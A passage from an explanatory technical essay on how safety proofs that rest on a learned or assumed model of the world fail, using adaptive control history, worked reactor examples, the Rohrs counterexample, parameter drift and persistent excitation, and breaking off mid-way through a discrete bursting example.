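# Safety guarantees that rest on a learned model of the world and how they break

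## How a learned model can support a guarantee

A safety guarantee for an automatic system is a mathematical proof that the system will stay within stated limits, such as a proof that a chemical reactor will never overheat. The proof is about a model, a set of equations that stands in for the real thing. Engineers sometimes write the model in advance. In other cases the system learns it from data, often while already running, and the proof has to cover every world the system might be in. Either way, the proof protects people only to the extent that the model fits the world.

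The best-documented evidence comes from adaptive control, the branch of engineering in which a controller adjusts its own parameters from measurements while it runs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field to 1950s autopilots for high-performance aircraft, which fly in conditions too varied for any single fixed setting. The best-known early rule, the "MIT rule" of 1958, moved each parameter in the direction that reduced the current error, and it could make a system unstable when the adjustment lagged too far behind the error. Researchers proved stability for a broad class of systems between 1978 and 1980. Arguments of the same form now appear in Guaranteed Safe AI, a programme for proving AI systems safe relative to a model of their surroundings.

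### Plant, controller and feedback

Engineers use "plant" to mean the real system they want to control, and "controller" to mean the rule that turns measurements into actions on the plant. AI researchers call this rule a policy (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*).

Take a reactor whose reaction gives off more heat the hotter it gets. Let y be its temperature in degrees above the target, and let u be the heating (if positive) or cooling (if negative) that the controller applies. A simple model is

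y′ = ay + u,

where y′ is the rate at which y changes and a is a number that measures how strongly a deviation feeds on itself. If a is 3 per hour and nobody intervenes, a deviation of one degree becomes twenty degrees within the hour.

A controller works in open loop if it follows a fixed schedule of heating and cooling, and by feedback if it acts on measurements of y. With feedback, the plant and controller affect each other and together form a closed loop. The simplest feedback is u = −ky, which cools in proportion to the excess temperature. The factor k is the controller's gain. Substituting this u into the model gives y′ = (a − k)y, so the deviation shrinks if k is larger than a and grows if k is smaller. A closed loop is stable if a plant that starts near the target stays near it, and asymptotically stable if the plant also returns to the target.

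Plants also respond with a delay. If an engineer feeds a sine wave into a stable linear plant, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency with a different height and a later peak. The ratio of the output's height to the input's is the plant's gain at that frequency. The delay, expressed as an angle with 360° for a full cycle, is its phase lag. The transfer function is the formula that gives both for every frequency. For the plant y′ = −y + u, it is 1/(s + 1), where s stands for differentiation. This plant's gain is 0.71 and its lag is 45° at one radian per second, and they are 0.10 and 84° at ten radians per second.

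Lag makes feedback dangerous. A correction that arrives half a cycle late, a lag of 180°, pushes in the same direction as the deviation it should oppose. If the gain around the loop exceeds one at the frequency where this happens, the oscillation typically grows.

### Learning the plant or adjusting the controller

Suppose now that the designer knows neither a nor the exact strength of the cooling, b, so the model is y′ = ay + bu. If both numbers were known, the gain k = (a + 1)/b would give the closed loop y′ = −y, which settles smoothly.

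Indirect adaptive control estimates a and b from the data and computes k from the estimates. It treats the estimates as if they were the true values, which engineers call certainty equivalence. According to *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 1989), practically all the algorithms in use rely on this practice. Direct adaptive control adjusts k without estimating a and b.

The indirect route looks more natural, but it was harder to justify rigorously. Feuer and Morse (1978) list the obstacles in *Adaptive Control of Single-Input, Single-Output Linear Systems*. The known results about estimators assumed bounded inputs, but inside a feedback loop boundedness is what has to be proved. The formula that computes the gain from the estimates is also usually nonlinear, and it is undefined for some estimates. In the reactor, (a + 1)/b becomes infinite if the estimate of b passes through zero on its way to the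 right value.

A model can fit all the data that a system produces even when the controller based on it fails to control the system. Morse (1990) gives an example in *Towards a Unified Theory of Parameter Adaptive Control*. To avoid dividing by zero, the designer lets k move gradually towards the value calculated from the estimates, at a speed proportional to the estimate of b. One resting point of the resulting system has a correct estimate of a, an estimate of zero for b, and a gain k of zero. Because the controller does nothing there, the wrong value of b has no effect on the predictions. The model predicts the output perfectly and learning stops, while the plant's output grows exponentially. Morse avoids this by building the sign of b into the learning rules, which requires the designer to know that sign.

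Direct control contains no explicit model of the plant, but its proofs assume that some fixed setting of the controller's parameters would make the closed loop behave as desired, even though nobody knows which setting it is. Whether such a setting exists depends on the form of the plant, so Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Control*, describe direct schemes as available for special types of plant model and control strategy. The model class of a direct controller is the set of plants for which a good setting exists. Vernade and colleagues compare this requirement to realizability in machine learning, the assumption that the truth (or here, a good enough policy) lies among the candidates.

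### One proof, line by line

The reactor with b = 1 is simple enough that we can prove everything. The plant is y′ = ay + u, where a is unknown, and the control is u = −ky. The learning rule is k′ = gy², where g is a positive number that sets the speed of learning, so the gain k increases as long as the temperature is off target.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that works like stored energy and never increases while the system runs. Here it is the sum of the squared temperature deviation and the squared distance between k and the reference gain k* = a + 1, which would give y′ = −y. The right-hand column lists the assumptions behind each line.

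| Line | Step | Assumption about the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | y′ = ay + u | The plant has exactly this form, and no disturbance acts on it |
| 2 | u = −ky, so y′ = (a − k)y | The sensor reports y exactly; the action reaches the plant at once and in full |
| 3 | V = y²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g) | A suitable k* exists, because the plant has the form in line 1 |
| 4 | V′ = yy′ + (k − k*)k′/g | k* stays fixed, so a stays fixed |
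| 5 | yy′ = (a − k)y² | Exact form and no disturbance, by way of line 2 |
| 6 | (k − k*)k′/g = (k − a − 1)y² | The learning rule works with the true y, free of measurement error |
| 7 | V′ = (a − k)y² + (k − a − 1)y² = −y² | All of the above |

The whole method depends on the unknown a cancelling in line 7. Since V never increases, y and k stay within limits set by the starting value of V. The total area under the curve of y² is also finite, because V loses exactly that amount and cannot fall below zero. Because y and k are bounded, the speed at which y changes is bounded too. A quantity that changes at a bounded speed and has a finite area under its square must go to zero, so the temperature returns to target whatever the value of a.

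A disturbance d, such as a draught that cools the vessel, changes line 1 to y′ = ay + u + d and line 7 to V′ = −y² + yd. The new term yd is positive when y and d have the same sign, and it outweighs −y² when y is also smaller in magnitude than d. V can then rise, so the proof no longer guarantees that the reactor behaves as intended, although it still may.

Nothing in the proof requires k to approach k*, or any other "true" value. In this example, we can calculate where k ends up because gy² + (k − a)² stays constant throughout the run. Let a = 3, g = 1, and let k start at zero. If the temperature starts 4 degrees above target, the constant is 16 + 9 = 25, and k comes to rest at 3 + 5 = 8. If it starts a tenth of a degree above, k comes to rest at almost exactly 6. The value k* is 4 in both runs. The final gain depends on the starting conditions as well as the reactor, so an engineer would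 be wrong to read it as a measurement of the reactor.

The same holds for larger systems. Feuer and Morse say that their theorems do not imply that the parameter errors vanish. They expect the errors to vanish only when the commands vary richly enough, a condition known as persistent excitation. In *Stability and Convergence of Adaptive Control Algorithms*, Valavani (1980) reports that in simulations the parameters almost never converged to their ideal values, although the output errors went to zero. Valavani did not find this surprising, since the controller's task is to remove the output error, which it had done.

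The constant quantity also shows how the temperature behaves on its way to zero. In the first run it rises from 4 degrees to 5 while the gain is still below a, then falls to zero. The proof shows that the peak is finite, but its height depends on the unknown a, so the proof does not rule out a peak high enough to burst the vessel.

### What the theorems of 1978 to 1980 proved

Most plants have more internal variables than the reactor, and the controller can often measure only one output. The general theorems therefore use a reference model, a set of equations that describe how the designer wants the plant to respond to commands. The controller has to keep every signal bounded and bring the tracking error, the difference between the plant's output and the reference model's, to zero.

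How hard this is depends on the plant's relative degree, which measures how indirectly the input acts on the output. In the reactor, heating changes how fast the temperature rises, so the input appears in the first derivative of the output and the relative degree is one. A force on a cart changes its acceleration, the second derivative of its position, so the relative degree is two. Adding a sluggish motor between the command and the force raises it to three. The transfer function of such a plant is a ratio of two polynomials. The roots of the numerator are the plant's zeros, the roots of the denominator are its poles, and the relative degree is the number of poles minus the number of zeros. If all the poles and zeros are stable, each unit of relative degree adds a phase lag that approaches 90° at high frequencies.

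A phase lag of 90° matters because of how these controllers learn. A typical rule multiplies the tracking error by the signal that a parameter acts on, and moves the parameter according to the sign of the product. For two sine waves, the average product is proportional to the cosine of the phase difference between them. It turns negative when the lag exceeds 90°, and the rule then moves the parameter the wrong way. Engineers call a stable transfer function positive real if it never shifts a sine wave by more than 90° in either direction. Åström finds the same limit in one of the simplest adaptive problems, adjusting a single gain under sinusoidal commands, where the rule based on positive realness has a stable equilibrium only if the process lags by at most 90°.

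When the relative degree is one, the designer can choose a positive real reference model, and the proof for the reactor carries over with little change. The Lyapunov function, which Annaswamy and Fradkov write out, is again a square of the error plus a square of the parameter error, and the unknown terms cancel in its derivative. For higher relative degrees, no positive real reference model works, because a controller without differentiators cannot make the plant respond more directly than its own relative degree allows. In 1974 Richard Monopoli proposed adding a computed signal to the tracking error so that the sum behaves as if the excess lag were absent. But the Lyapunov function then bounds the augmented error and no longer the plant itself, as Valavani explains. Feuer and Morse report that Monopoli's stability argument also contained errors.

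The August 1978 issue of the *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* carried two papers on the problem. In *Stable adaptive controller design*, Narendra and Valavani (1978) proved stability from any starting point for plants of relative degree at most two (at most two more poles than zeros), and stated the remaining case as a conjecture. Feuer and Morse proved that a stable controller exists for every relative degree. Their controller feeds an extra signal into the plant, and for any bounded command and any starting state it keeps all signals bounded and brings the tracking error to zero. They conceded that the controller was complex, and in a survey two years later Valavani judged it impractical.

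Simpler controllers soon followed. *Stable adaptive controller design, part II* (Narendra, Lin and Valavani, 1980) proved stability for a structure close to the one in the conjecture, with one additional feedback term. Morse contributed two more algorithms. For controllers that run on a computer and act at fixed intervals, *Discrete-time multivariable adaptive control* (Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines, 1980) proved that the inputs and outputs stay bounded and the tracking error goes to zero, even for plants with several inputs and outputs. *Generalization of results on multivariable adaptive control* (Goodwin and Long, 1980) extended this result to a wider class of plants.

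These results let a designer connect a controller to a plant with unknown parameters, even an unstable one, and know that the plant would settle. The plant still had to meet some conditions, and Morse lists the four classical ones for plants with one input and one output.

The designer must know the sign of the plant's gain, that is, whether raising the input eventually raises or lowers the output. Suppose someone has connected the reactor's cooling backwards. The closed loop becomes y′ = (a + k)y, and the learning rule keeps raising k, which makes the loop less stable. If a is positive, the temperature goes to infinity in finite time.

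The plant's zeros must be stable. If a zero is unstable, some growing input has no effect on the output, so a controller could hold the output perfectly on target while its commands grew without limit. Feuer and Morse need this assumption in their proof to get from a bounded output to a bounded input.

The designer also needs an upper bound on the plant's order, which is its number of poles. The bound determines how many parameters the controller has. In a simple version of Feuer and Morse's design, a bound of n gives 2n + 1 parameters. If the plant has more than n poles, there may be no setting of those parameters that reproduces the reference model.

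The last condition is that the designer knows the relative degree exactly. For discrete-time controllers, the corresponding condition is that the plant's pure delay is a whole number of sampling periods and that the designer knows this number (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*).

Some of these four conditions are harder to meet than others. An engineer usually knows whether a valve heats or cools, and can set a generous bound on the order, though this makes the controller bigger. The relative degree is harder to know, because any small lag in a sensor or motor that the model leaves out adds to it. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) make the same point about positive realness, which small neglected time constants can destroy. Feuer and Morse granted that the conditions on order and relative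 degree might seem severe. They showed that their way of representing the plant made these conditions unavoidable, but left open whether another approach could do with less. By 1990, according to Morse, later work had relaxed the classical conditions a good deal.

Some further conditions are too basic to appear on the list. The plant must be linear, its parameters must not change, and there must be no noise or disturbance. Valavani notes that the new proofs covered only deterministic systems, and that the most rigorous results for noisy systems held only locally, near the desired behaviour.

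### The general form

Each of these theorems has the form "if the world is in class M and the disturbances are in class D, then the system is safe." Ortega, Praly and Landau (1985) describe adaptive control in these terms, as a field that represents uncertainty as a set of possible parameters for a chosen structure. Learning handles the uncertainty within M, but the proof does not apply outside M. For the theorems of 1978 to 1980, M contains the linear plants with constant parameters that meet the four conditions, D contains no disturbances, and "safe" means that signals stay bounded and the tracking error goes to zero.

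We can make a stronger statement about the reactor. Let M contain every plant y′ = ay + u with a constant a of at most 3, let D again be empty, and start with y = 4, k = 0 and g = 1. Then the temperature never rises more than 5 degrees above target. A reactor with a = 10 lies outside this M, and although the controller eventually brings it under control, the temperature first climbs to 10.8 degrees above target. If the cooling responds with a lag, no value of a describes the plant. The signals in plants with such unmodeled dynamics may not even stay bounded, and Rohrs and colleagues produced simulations in which they did not.

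## When the real system has behaviour the model leaves out

The proof for the reactor assumes that nothing disturbs the temperature and that the cooling acts at once. No real reactor meets either condition. A small disturbance or a small lag in the cooling does no harm by itself, but the two together can make the reactor unstable after months in which the controller seemed to be improving.

### The reactor with a disturbance and a lag

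Suppose that a warm room heats the vessel at a constant rate d, so the plant is y′ = ay + u + d. The control u = −ky and the learning rule k′ = gy² stay as they were. Once k is well above a, the temperature settles much faster than the gain changes. We can therefore hold k fixed for a moment and ask where the temperature comes to rest. The answer is

y = d/(k − a).

This is not zero, so k keeps rising. Its speed is k′ = gd²/(k − a)², and integrating gives approximately

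(k − a)³ = 3gd²t.

The gain k grows without limit, though ever more slowly, which engineers call parameter drift. At this resting temperature, the disturbance term in V′ outweighs −y² once k exceeds k* = a + 1. V increases from then on, so it no longer bounds k.

If the reactor had exactly the form in the model, the drift would be harmless and even useful, because a higher gain holds the temperature closer to target. As k went to infinity, y would slowly approach zero.

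Now let the heating and cooling equipment respond with two small lags, each with the transfer function 1/(0.1s + 1). If the unit of time is an hour, each lag is about six minutes. With a = 1 and a fixed k, the closed loop is stable if all the roots of

0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (k − 1) = 0

are stable. For a cubic with positive coefficients, this requires the product of the two middle coefficients to exceed the product of the two outer ones. So 0.19 × 0.8 must be larger than 0.01(k − 1), which means that k must stay below 16.2. Above that value the temperature swings up and down about every 42 minutes, and the swings grow. A designer who fixed k at 2 would have a wide margin.

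With both the disturbance and the lags, the learning rule raises k past the margin. With g = 1 and d = 0.5 degrees per hour, the gain is about 5 after 100 hours, and the temperature rests 0.12 degrees above target. After 1,000 hours, the gain is about 10 and the deviation is 0.055 degrees. The gain reaches 16.2 after about 4,700 hours, or six and a half months, when the deviation is 0.033 degrees. Until then, anyone watching the temperature would have seen only improvement. Oscillations then begin to grow, slowly at first. Since k′ = gy² is never negative, the gain cannot fall, and the oscillations make it rise faster.

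The formula also shows that a quieter room or slower learning only delays the drift. Halving d makes it take four times as long, and halving g twice as long, but k still reaches 16.2.

If a linear closed loop with fixed gains is stable, a bounded disturbance can only produce a bounded response. In an adaptive loop, the disturbance also changes the gains, so stability depends on which commands and disturbances arrive, as Rohrs and colleagues stress.

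### The MIT rule and averaging

Unmodeled lag can also defeat a learning rule without any disturbance. The earliest case is the MIT rule, which changes a parameter θ according to

θ′ = −g e (∂e/∂θ),

where e is the tracking error. In its simplest use, θ multiplies the command r before the command enters the plant. If P is the plant's transfer function and M is the reference model's, then e = θPr − Mr, and the derivative of e with respect to θ is Pr. The designer does not know P, so the rule uses the model's response Mr instead.

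Let r be a sine wave and let the learning be slow. Because θ hardly changes during one cycle, we can hold it fixed, average the rule over the cycle, and then let θ move at the average speed. This is the method of averaging. It relies on a separation of time scales, as did the calculation for the reactor, where the temperature settled while the gain stood almost still. For the MIT rule it gives

θ′ = −(g/2)(|P||M| θ cos φ − |M|²),

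where |P| and |M| are the gains at the frequency of the command, and φ is the plant's extra phase lag compared with the model. The limit is again a lag of 90°. Below it θ settles, and between 90° and 180° θ grows exponentially. The learning rate g multiplies the whole right-hand side, so a smaller g slows the growth but cannot stop it.

Suppose the model is 1/(s + 1) and the real plant also has the reactor's two neglected lags. For slow commands, θ settles near the correct value of 1. At 5 radians per unit of time, the extra lag is 53° and the rule is still stable, but θ settles at about 2.1, roughly twice the correct value. The extra lag reaches 90° at 10 radians per unit of time, and for any faster sine wave θ diverges. A test with slow commands would not reveal either problem. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, calls the failure of the MIT rule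 unpredictable and counts the rule among several methods that proved deficient for reasons that were not immediately apparent.

Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) proved a general version for several parameters and periodic signals in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*. Each frequency affects stability according to its energy and the phase lag of the relevant part of the loop. Roughly, slow learning is stable if the frequencies with a lag below 90° outweigh those with a lag above 90°, and unstable if the reverse is true. In the unstable case, the parameters drift even if the signals vary richly and the learning is infinitesimally slow. The result applies only to small deviations from the intended behaviour and assumes that the plant is stable before learning starts.

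In the 1960s and early 1970s, researchers replaced the MIT rule with rules derived from Lyapunov functions. Annaswamy and Fradkov remark that the MIT rule had, in effect, used only part of such a function, because it accounted for the performance error but not the parameter error. The new rules removed the weakness only for plants in the model class, because a plant outside it could still delay the error by more than 90°.

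### The Rohrs counterexample

Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein produced both kinds of failure in one small example. Valavani had herself co-authored two of the stability proofs that it called into question. The plant is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229),

and the reference model is 3/(s + 3). The designer models only the factor 2/(s + 1). The other factor is the unmodeled dynamics. It has two well-damped poles that are about fifteen times as fast as the modeled one, and it barely affects slow signals.

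The control is u = k_r r + k_y y, where r is the command and y is the measured output. The learning rules are k_r′ = −re and k_y′ = −ye. Without the neglected factor, the gains k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1 would reproduce the reference model exactly, and the theorems would guarantee success. With the factor included, a controller with fixed gains is stable for every k_y between about −17 and 0.5, so it would be safe at these gains and at the simulations' starting values, k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65.

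Rohrs and colleagues trace the problem to the structure of the learning rule. The rule multiplies the error e by a signal w, which here is either r or y, and integrates the product to get a parameter. The controller then multiplies that parameter by w again to get its contribution to u. They prove that the gain of this operation, defined as the largest possible ratio of output size to input size, is infinite. The size of a signal here is the square root of the area under its square.

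To see why, let w = b + c sin ωt and e = E sin(ωt + φ). Their product has a constant part, ½cE cos φ. When the rule integrates it, the constant becomes a ramp, ½cEt cos φ. Multiplying by w again gives a term

½c²Et cos φ sin ωt.

The error has a constant amplitude, but this term grows in proportion to time, so the ratio of output to input eventually exceeds any limit unless cos φ is zero.

An infinite gain does no harm if the real system belongs to the model class, because the proofs rely on phase. If the rest of the loop never lags by more than 90°, the whole loop stays stable however large the gain becomes. Rohrs and colleagues describe two ways the loop can fail when the system is outside the class.

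One behaviour a model can leave out is phase reversal. With the starting gains, the controlled plant's output lags its input by 180° at 16.1 radians per second, so corrections at that frequency reinforce the error. The error grows in proportion to time until the gain around the loop exceeds one, and then every signal grows very quickly.

The other is drift, which can happen even if the error doesn't grow. If the error stays constant in size and correlated with w, it adds the ramp ½cEt cos φ to the parameter. Eventually k_y passes −17 and the loop becomes unstable, as the reactor did at k = 16.2.

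### The simulations

The simulations tested both mechanisms. The disturbance was added to the measured output, as sensor noise would be.

| Command r | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | Unstable through phase reversal |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | No instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable through phase reversal |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Unstable through drift |
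| 0 | 3.0 (constant) | Unstable through drift |

In the run with the command at 16.1 radians per second, the output and the gains grew steadily until the output diverged, within 20 seconds. The gains were still well inside the range where linear analysis predicts a stable loop. Rohrs and colleagues chose the large amplitude of 1.85 so that the instability would appear within a reasonable simulation time.

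The run with a command at 8 radians per second is the exception. With the starting gains, the lag at that frequency is 133°, as Rohrs and colleagues noted in their 1983 report, so the condition in the stability proofs fails. Averaging explains why the loop can still remain stable. If we ignore the small constant in the command, the plant matches the reference model exactly at this frequency when k_y ≈ −5.1 and k_r ≈ 1.3. With those gains, the controlled plant has the same lag as the reference model, 69°, and slow learning near them is stable. As the command frequency rises towards 16.1 radians per second, the matching gains move towards k_y = −17 and k_r = 0, which is the edge of stability, so there are no safe values left for the gains to settle at.

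A disturbance in the measurement is harder to avoid, because it enters both factors of the product ye. When the command is constant, k_r can adjust until the average output is right. The average rate of change of k_y is then minus the mean square of whatever disturbance remains in the measurement. A mean square is never negative, so k_y drifts downwards whatever the frequency of the disturbance. In the run with 0.5 sin 8t, the output appeared to settle into a small steady oscillation while k_y drifted towards the edge of the stable range.

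The run with a constant disturbance of 3.0 follows almost the same law as the reactor. The measured output rests at 3/(1 + 2K), where K is −k_y. K grows at a rate equal to the square of that output, so (1 + 2K)³ grows as 54t and K reaches the crossing at 17 after about 800 seconds. In the simulation, which is plotted to 1,120 seconds, the output also settled for a long time before the instability appeared.

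Rohrs and colleagues also tried a plant whose neglected poles were slower and less well damped, with a disturbance of only 0.1 sin 8t. The gains drifted more slowly but had less far to drift before the loop became unstable, so it failed in about the same time as the original plant's loop did with 0.5 sin 8t. The researchers concluded that the size of the disturbance affects only how long the loop takes to fail, and that this time is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output.

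These runs used one algorithm, but other algorithms have the same problem. In the doctoral thesis *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), Rohrs analysed four classes of continuous-time algorithms and three classes of discrete-time ones, including self-tuning regulators, and found an operator with infinite gain in all of them. The list of mechanisms also grew when Ioannou and Kokotovic distinguished five in *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (1984), including parameter drift, high-frequency instability and instability from learning too fast.

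### The dispute

The four researchers' conclusions became milder over three years. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) wrote that the algorithms could not be used in practice because the physical system would eventually become unstable. In a 1983 report, Rohrs and colleagues still held that existing algorithms could not be "serious practical alternatives to other methods of control" unless someone removed their adverse reaction to disturbances and persistent errors. The 1985 article allowed the algorithms' use where engineers could guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable or using other "safety nets". It also called for research into how adaptive systems already in operation differed from the theoretical ones.

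The evidence had also changed. The 1982 version reported instability from extremely small disturbances, including a constant one of 3 × 10⁻⁶. In 1983 Rohrs and colleagues thanked Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotovic for pointing out errors in those simulations, and the corrected run used a constant disturbance of 3.0, a million times larger. Because the time to failure depends on the square of the disturbance, the formula above gives about 25 million years for a disturbance of 3 × 10⁻⁶. The claim that any disturbance, however small, will eventually destabilise the loop still held after the correction, but it has no practical importance for very small disturbances.

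The 1985 article also dropped the claim, made in 1982 and 1983, that every command that leaves a persistent tracking error is dangerous. A persistent error moves the parameters only if it is correlated with the signals in the learning rule, and this correlation can vanish because the error changes as the gains change. The proof of infinite gain cannot rule this out because it assumes the form of the error in advance.

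The journal noted that the article had stirred discussion for years and printed it with a commentary by Karl Johan Åström. Åström thought the infinite-gain argument missed part of the problem, which he attributed to the commands. A constant command carries enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller adjusts two, so many pairs of gains give the same constant output. These pairs form a curve. Nothing in the data holds the gains at one point on that curve, so a disturbance can push them along it until the loop becomes unstable.

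A sinusoidal command supplies enough information to estimate two parameters. According to Åström, unmodeled dynamics then cause no difficulty if the sine wave is slow enough for the model to be accurate and strong enough to outweigh high-frequency inputs and noise. His common-sense rule is "don't fit a model to bad data," so when the commands do not meet these conditions, the designer can add a test signal or switch off the learning.

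This explanation accounts for the drift runs, where the command was constant, and fits the contrast between commands at 8 and 16.1 radians per second. A remedy that depends on the command is not always available, though, because the user usually chooses the command. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that rich commands could help, but warned that they would have to be strong at low frequencies and that the system might still tolerate only extremely small modeling errors and disturbances.

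The two camps also reported different but compatible findings about filters. Rohrs and colleagues reported that low-pass filtering of the output did not fix the basic problem, and that filtering the error only moved the dangerous frequency lower. Kokotovic and colleagues found that suitable filtering could make slow learning more stable. A filter on the error alone adds its own lag. In the arrangement Kokotovic and colleagues proposed, only the squared gain of the filter enters the stability criterion, so the filter can weaken the bad frequencies without shifting the phase of the good ones. To use it, the designer has to know in advance where the bad frequencies lie.

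Twenty years later, Anderson described the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. The known stability proofs required positive realness, which unmodeled dynamics destroy. The main objection was that this does not show real adaptive systems are unstable, because positive realness is sufficient for stability and nobody had shown that it was necessary. Anderson nevertheless thought that practitioners had good reason to distrust adaptive control, because its methods had often failed in unexpected ways.

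### What the example proved

The article's own run at 8 radians per second supports Anderson's objection, since the loop remained stable even though the condition in the proofs did not hold. The infinite gain does not establish instability either. An ordinary integrator has infinite gain by the same definition, because it turns a constant input into a ramp, and engineers routinely use integrators in stable control loops.

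The claim that instability would follow "with a high probability" had even less support. A probability requires some account of how often different commands and disturbances occur, and the researchers gave none. They set the sine wave to the exact frequency where the lag was 180° and made its amplitude six times the constant part of the command. That is a fair way to look for a failure, but it does not measure how often the failure would happen in service.

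The simulations still show, by a single counterexample, that the theorems of 1978 to 1980 do not hold even roughly for every plant near the model class. The Rohrs plant is very close to the class by the usual standards of engineering. Its neglected poles are fast and well damped, and they would hardly affect a controller with sensible fixed gains. Yet the adaptive controller failed under a bounded command without any disturbance, and under a constant command with a bounded disturbance.

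When a sufficient condition for stability fails, the controller may still be stable, but the proof of its safety is gone. That is serious for someone deciding whether to rely on it, because the only evidence left is experience with the inputs that someone has tried. The missing proof is enough to justify the 1985 advice to keep a backup controller. The outright rejection of adaptive controllers in 1983 would have needed evidence that they usually fail, which the example could not provide.

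A guarantee is still possible for the plant in this example. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) uses a controller that adapts only the feedback gain and caps its magnitude at 16.7, just inside the limit of 17. The paper proves that all signals stay bounded for any bounded command. With the command at 16.1 radians per second, the gain took 1,377 seconds to climb to the region next to the cap and then stayed there. With the same command and no cap, the loop became unstable. Choosing the cap, though, requires some knowledge of the dynamics that the model leaves out.

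The question has remained open for each new kind of learned controller. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) cites the Rohrs result as one of the reports that showed how fragile the guarantees of the 1970s were. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, warns that low prediction error alone does not guarantee stability. The reactor's shrinking error was in its temperature rather than in a prediction, and it gave no warning either.

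Newer theorems often include the unmodelled part explicitly and bound its size. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability as long as the mismatch between the real system and the model stays below a fixed threshold, which depends on the model, the noise and the starting conditions. If the model is a neural network, making it deeper or wider may reduce the mismatch. But it can also make the model more sensitive to small changes in its inputs, which lowers the threshold, so a more accurate model may leave a smaller margin.

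## When the data stop telling the model anything

When a controller works well, it holds its plant steady, so the data contain almost no new information about the plant. The learning rule keeps running and fits the parameters to the remaining noise and small disturbances. In the Rohrs runs with a constant command, this made the gains drift out of the stable range. There is an exact condition for how much a plant must move for learning to work, at least when the model class contains the true plant.

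### Persistent excitation

Most learning rules in adaptive control predict a measurement as a weighted sum φ₁θ̂₁ + φ₂θ̂₂ + …, written φᵀθ̂. The θ̂ are the estimated parameters, and the φ are the measured signals that multiply them, together called the regressor. The regressor is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers T and α such that, at every time t,

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI, integrated from t to t + T.

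An equivalent form, which Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability*, use in one of their proofs, is easier to read. For every vector w of length one,

∫ (φᵀw)² dτ ≥ α.

If the estimates are wrong by one unit in the direction w, the prediction is wrong by φᵀw, and the integral is the total squared prediction error this causes over a window of length T. Persistent excitation means that a mistake in any direction causes a noticeable prediction error in every such window.

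If the condition holds and there is no noise, the basic gradient rule makes the parameter error shrink exponentially. The guaranteed rate can be much slower than the actual rate. With the regressor (sin t, cos t) and a learning rate of one, the formula that Jenkins and colleagues give guarantees that the squared error falls by at least 6% in each cycle, while the actual fall is 99.8%.

For a linear plant, the condition depends on the number of frequencies in the input. Once the plant has settled, its response to a sine wave shows the gain and phase lag at that frequency, which give two equations for the unknown coefficients. A constant input has no phase, so it gives one equation. A transfer function with m unknown coefficients in the numerator and n in the denominator therefore needs an input with m + n frequencies, counting a constant as one and a sinusoid as two.

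The user chooses the command, but the regressor also contains the plant's own output, which depends on how wrong the parameter estimates are. Jenkins and colleagues show that a rich command therefore gives a weaker guarantee than a rich regressor. The errors still go to zero, but arbitrarily slowly from some starting points, and a bounded disturbance may then make the system's signals grow without limit. The excitation also has to be strong enough. Annaswamy and Fradkov recount a result that the signals stay bounded if the level of excitation exceeds the largest disturbance multiplied by a constant that depends on the design.

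### Learning only a ratio

Anderson's example of too little excitation is the first-order plant

y′ + cy = bu,

with b and c unknown. Suppose the setpoint r is constant and the plant has settled. Then y′ is zero and cy = bu, so the data reveal the ratio b/c and nothing else. Estimates that are both twice the true values fit as well as the true values do. We can write all the estimates that fit as ĉ = λc and b̂ = λb. Noise makes y and u fluctuate a little, and each fluctuation nudges the estimates along this line, where nothing pulls them back.

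Let the designer aim for y′ = −(y − r). A controller that takes the estimates as true applies u = ((ĉ − 1)y + r)/b̂, and in the real plant this gives

y′ = −(y − r)/λ.

For every positive λ the output settles exactly at r, so the settled output is always consistent with the estimates. But λ affects the speed of recovery from an upset, which is four times as slow as intended at λ = 4 and ten times as fast at λ = 0.1. If both estimates drift through zero, λ becomes negative and the loop is unstable. A real plant would become unstable before λ reached zero, because a fast loop needs a high gain. With c = 1 and the two small lags of the reactor, the stability limit is λ = 0.04.

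A sampled controller tolerates much less error in b̂. Take the plant y(t+1) = ay(t) + bu(t) and a controller that tries to reach the setpoint in one step. If the estimates fit the settled data, each deviation from the setpoint is 1 − 1/λ times the one before, where λ is again the ratio of b̂ to b. The loop is unstable when b̂ is below half the true value. At exactly half, the factor is −1 and the output keeps jumping from one side of the setpoint to the other. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe this as the most troublesome case and the source of bursting.

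When the loop becomes unstable, y and u start to vary strongly enough for the data to distinguish b from c. The learning rule then corrects both estimates, and the loop becomes stable again. Once the output settles, the data no longer distinguish b from c, and the estimates start to drift again. An operator sees a long quiet period, a sudden burst of oscillation and another quiet period, with no outside event large enough to explain the burst.

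### Åström's discrete example

In the previous example the truth lay in the model class. A model that leaves something out can burst even without noise, as Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, shows with a single unknown parameter. The plant is

y(t+1) = 1.5y(t) + a + u(t),

and the model is y(t+1) = θy(t) + u(t), which leaves out the constant a. The setpoint is 1, so the controller applies u = 1 − θ̂y. After each step, the estimator corrects θ̂ by

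0.1 · y(t) · e / (0.1 + y(t)²),

where e is the error of the model's prediction of y(t+1). The two constants of 0.1 are the estimator's settings.

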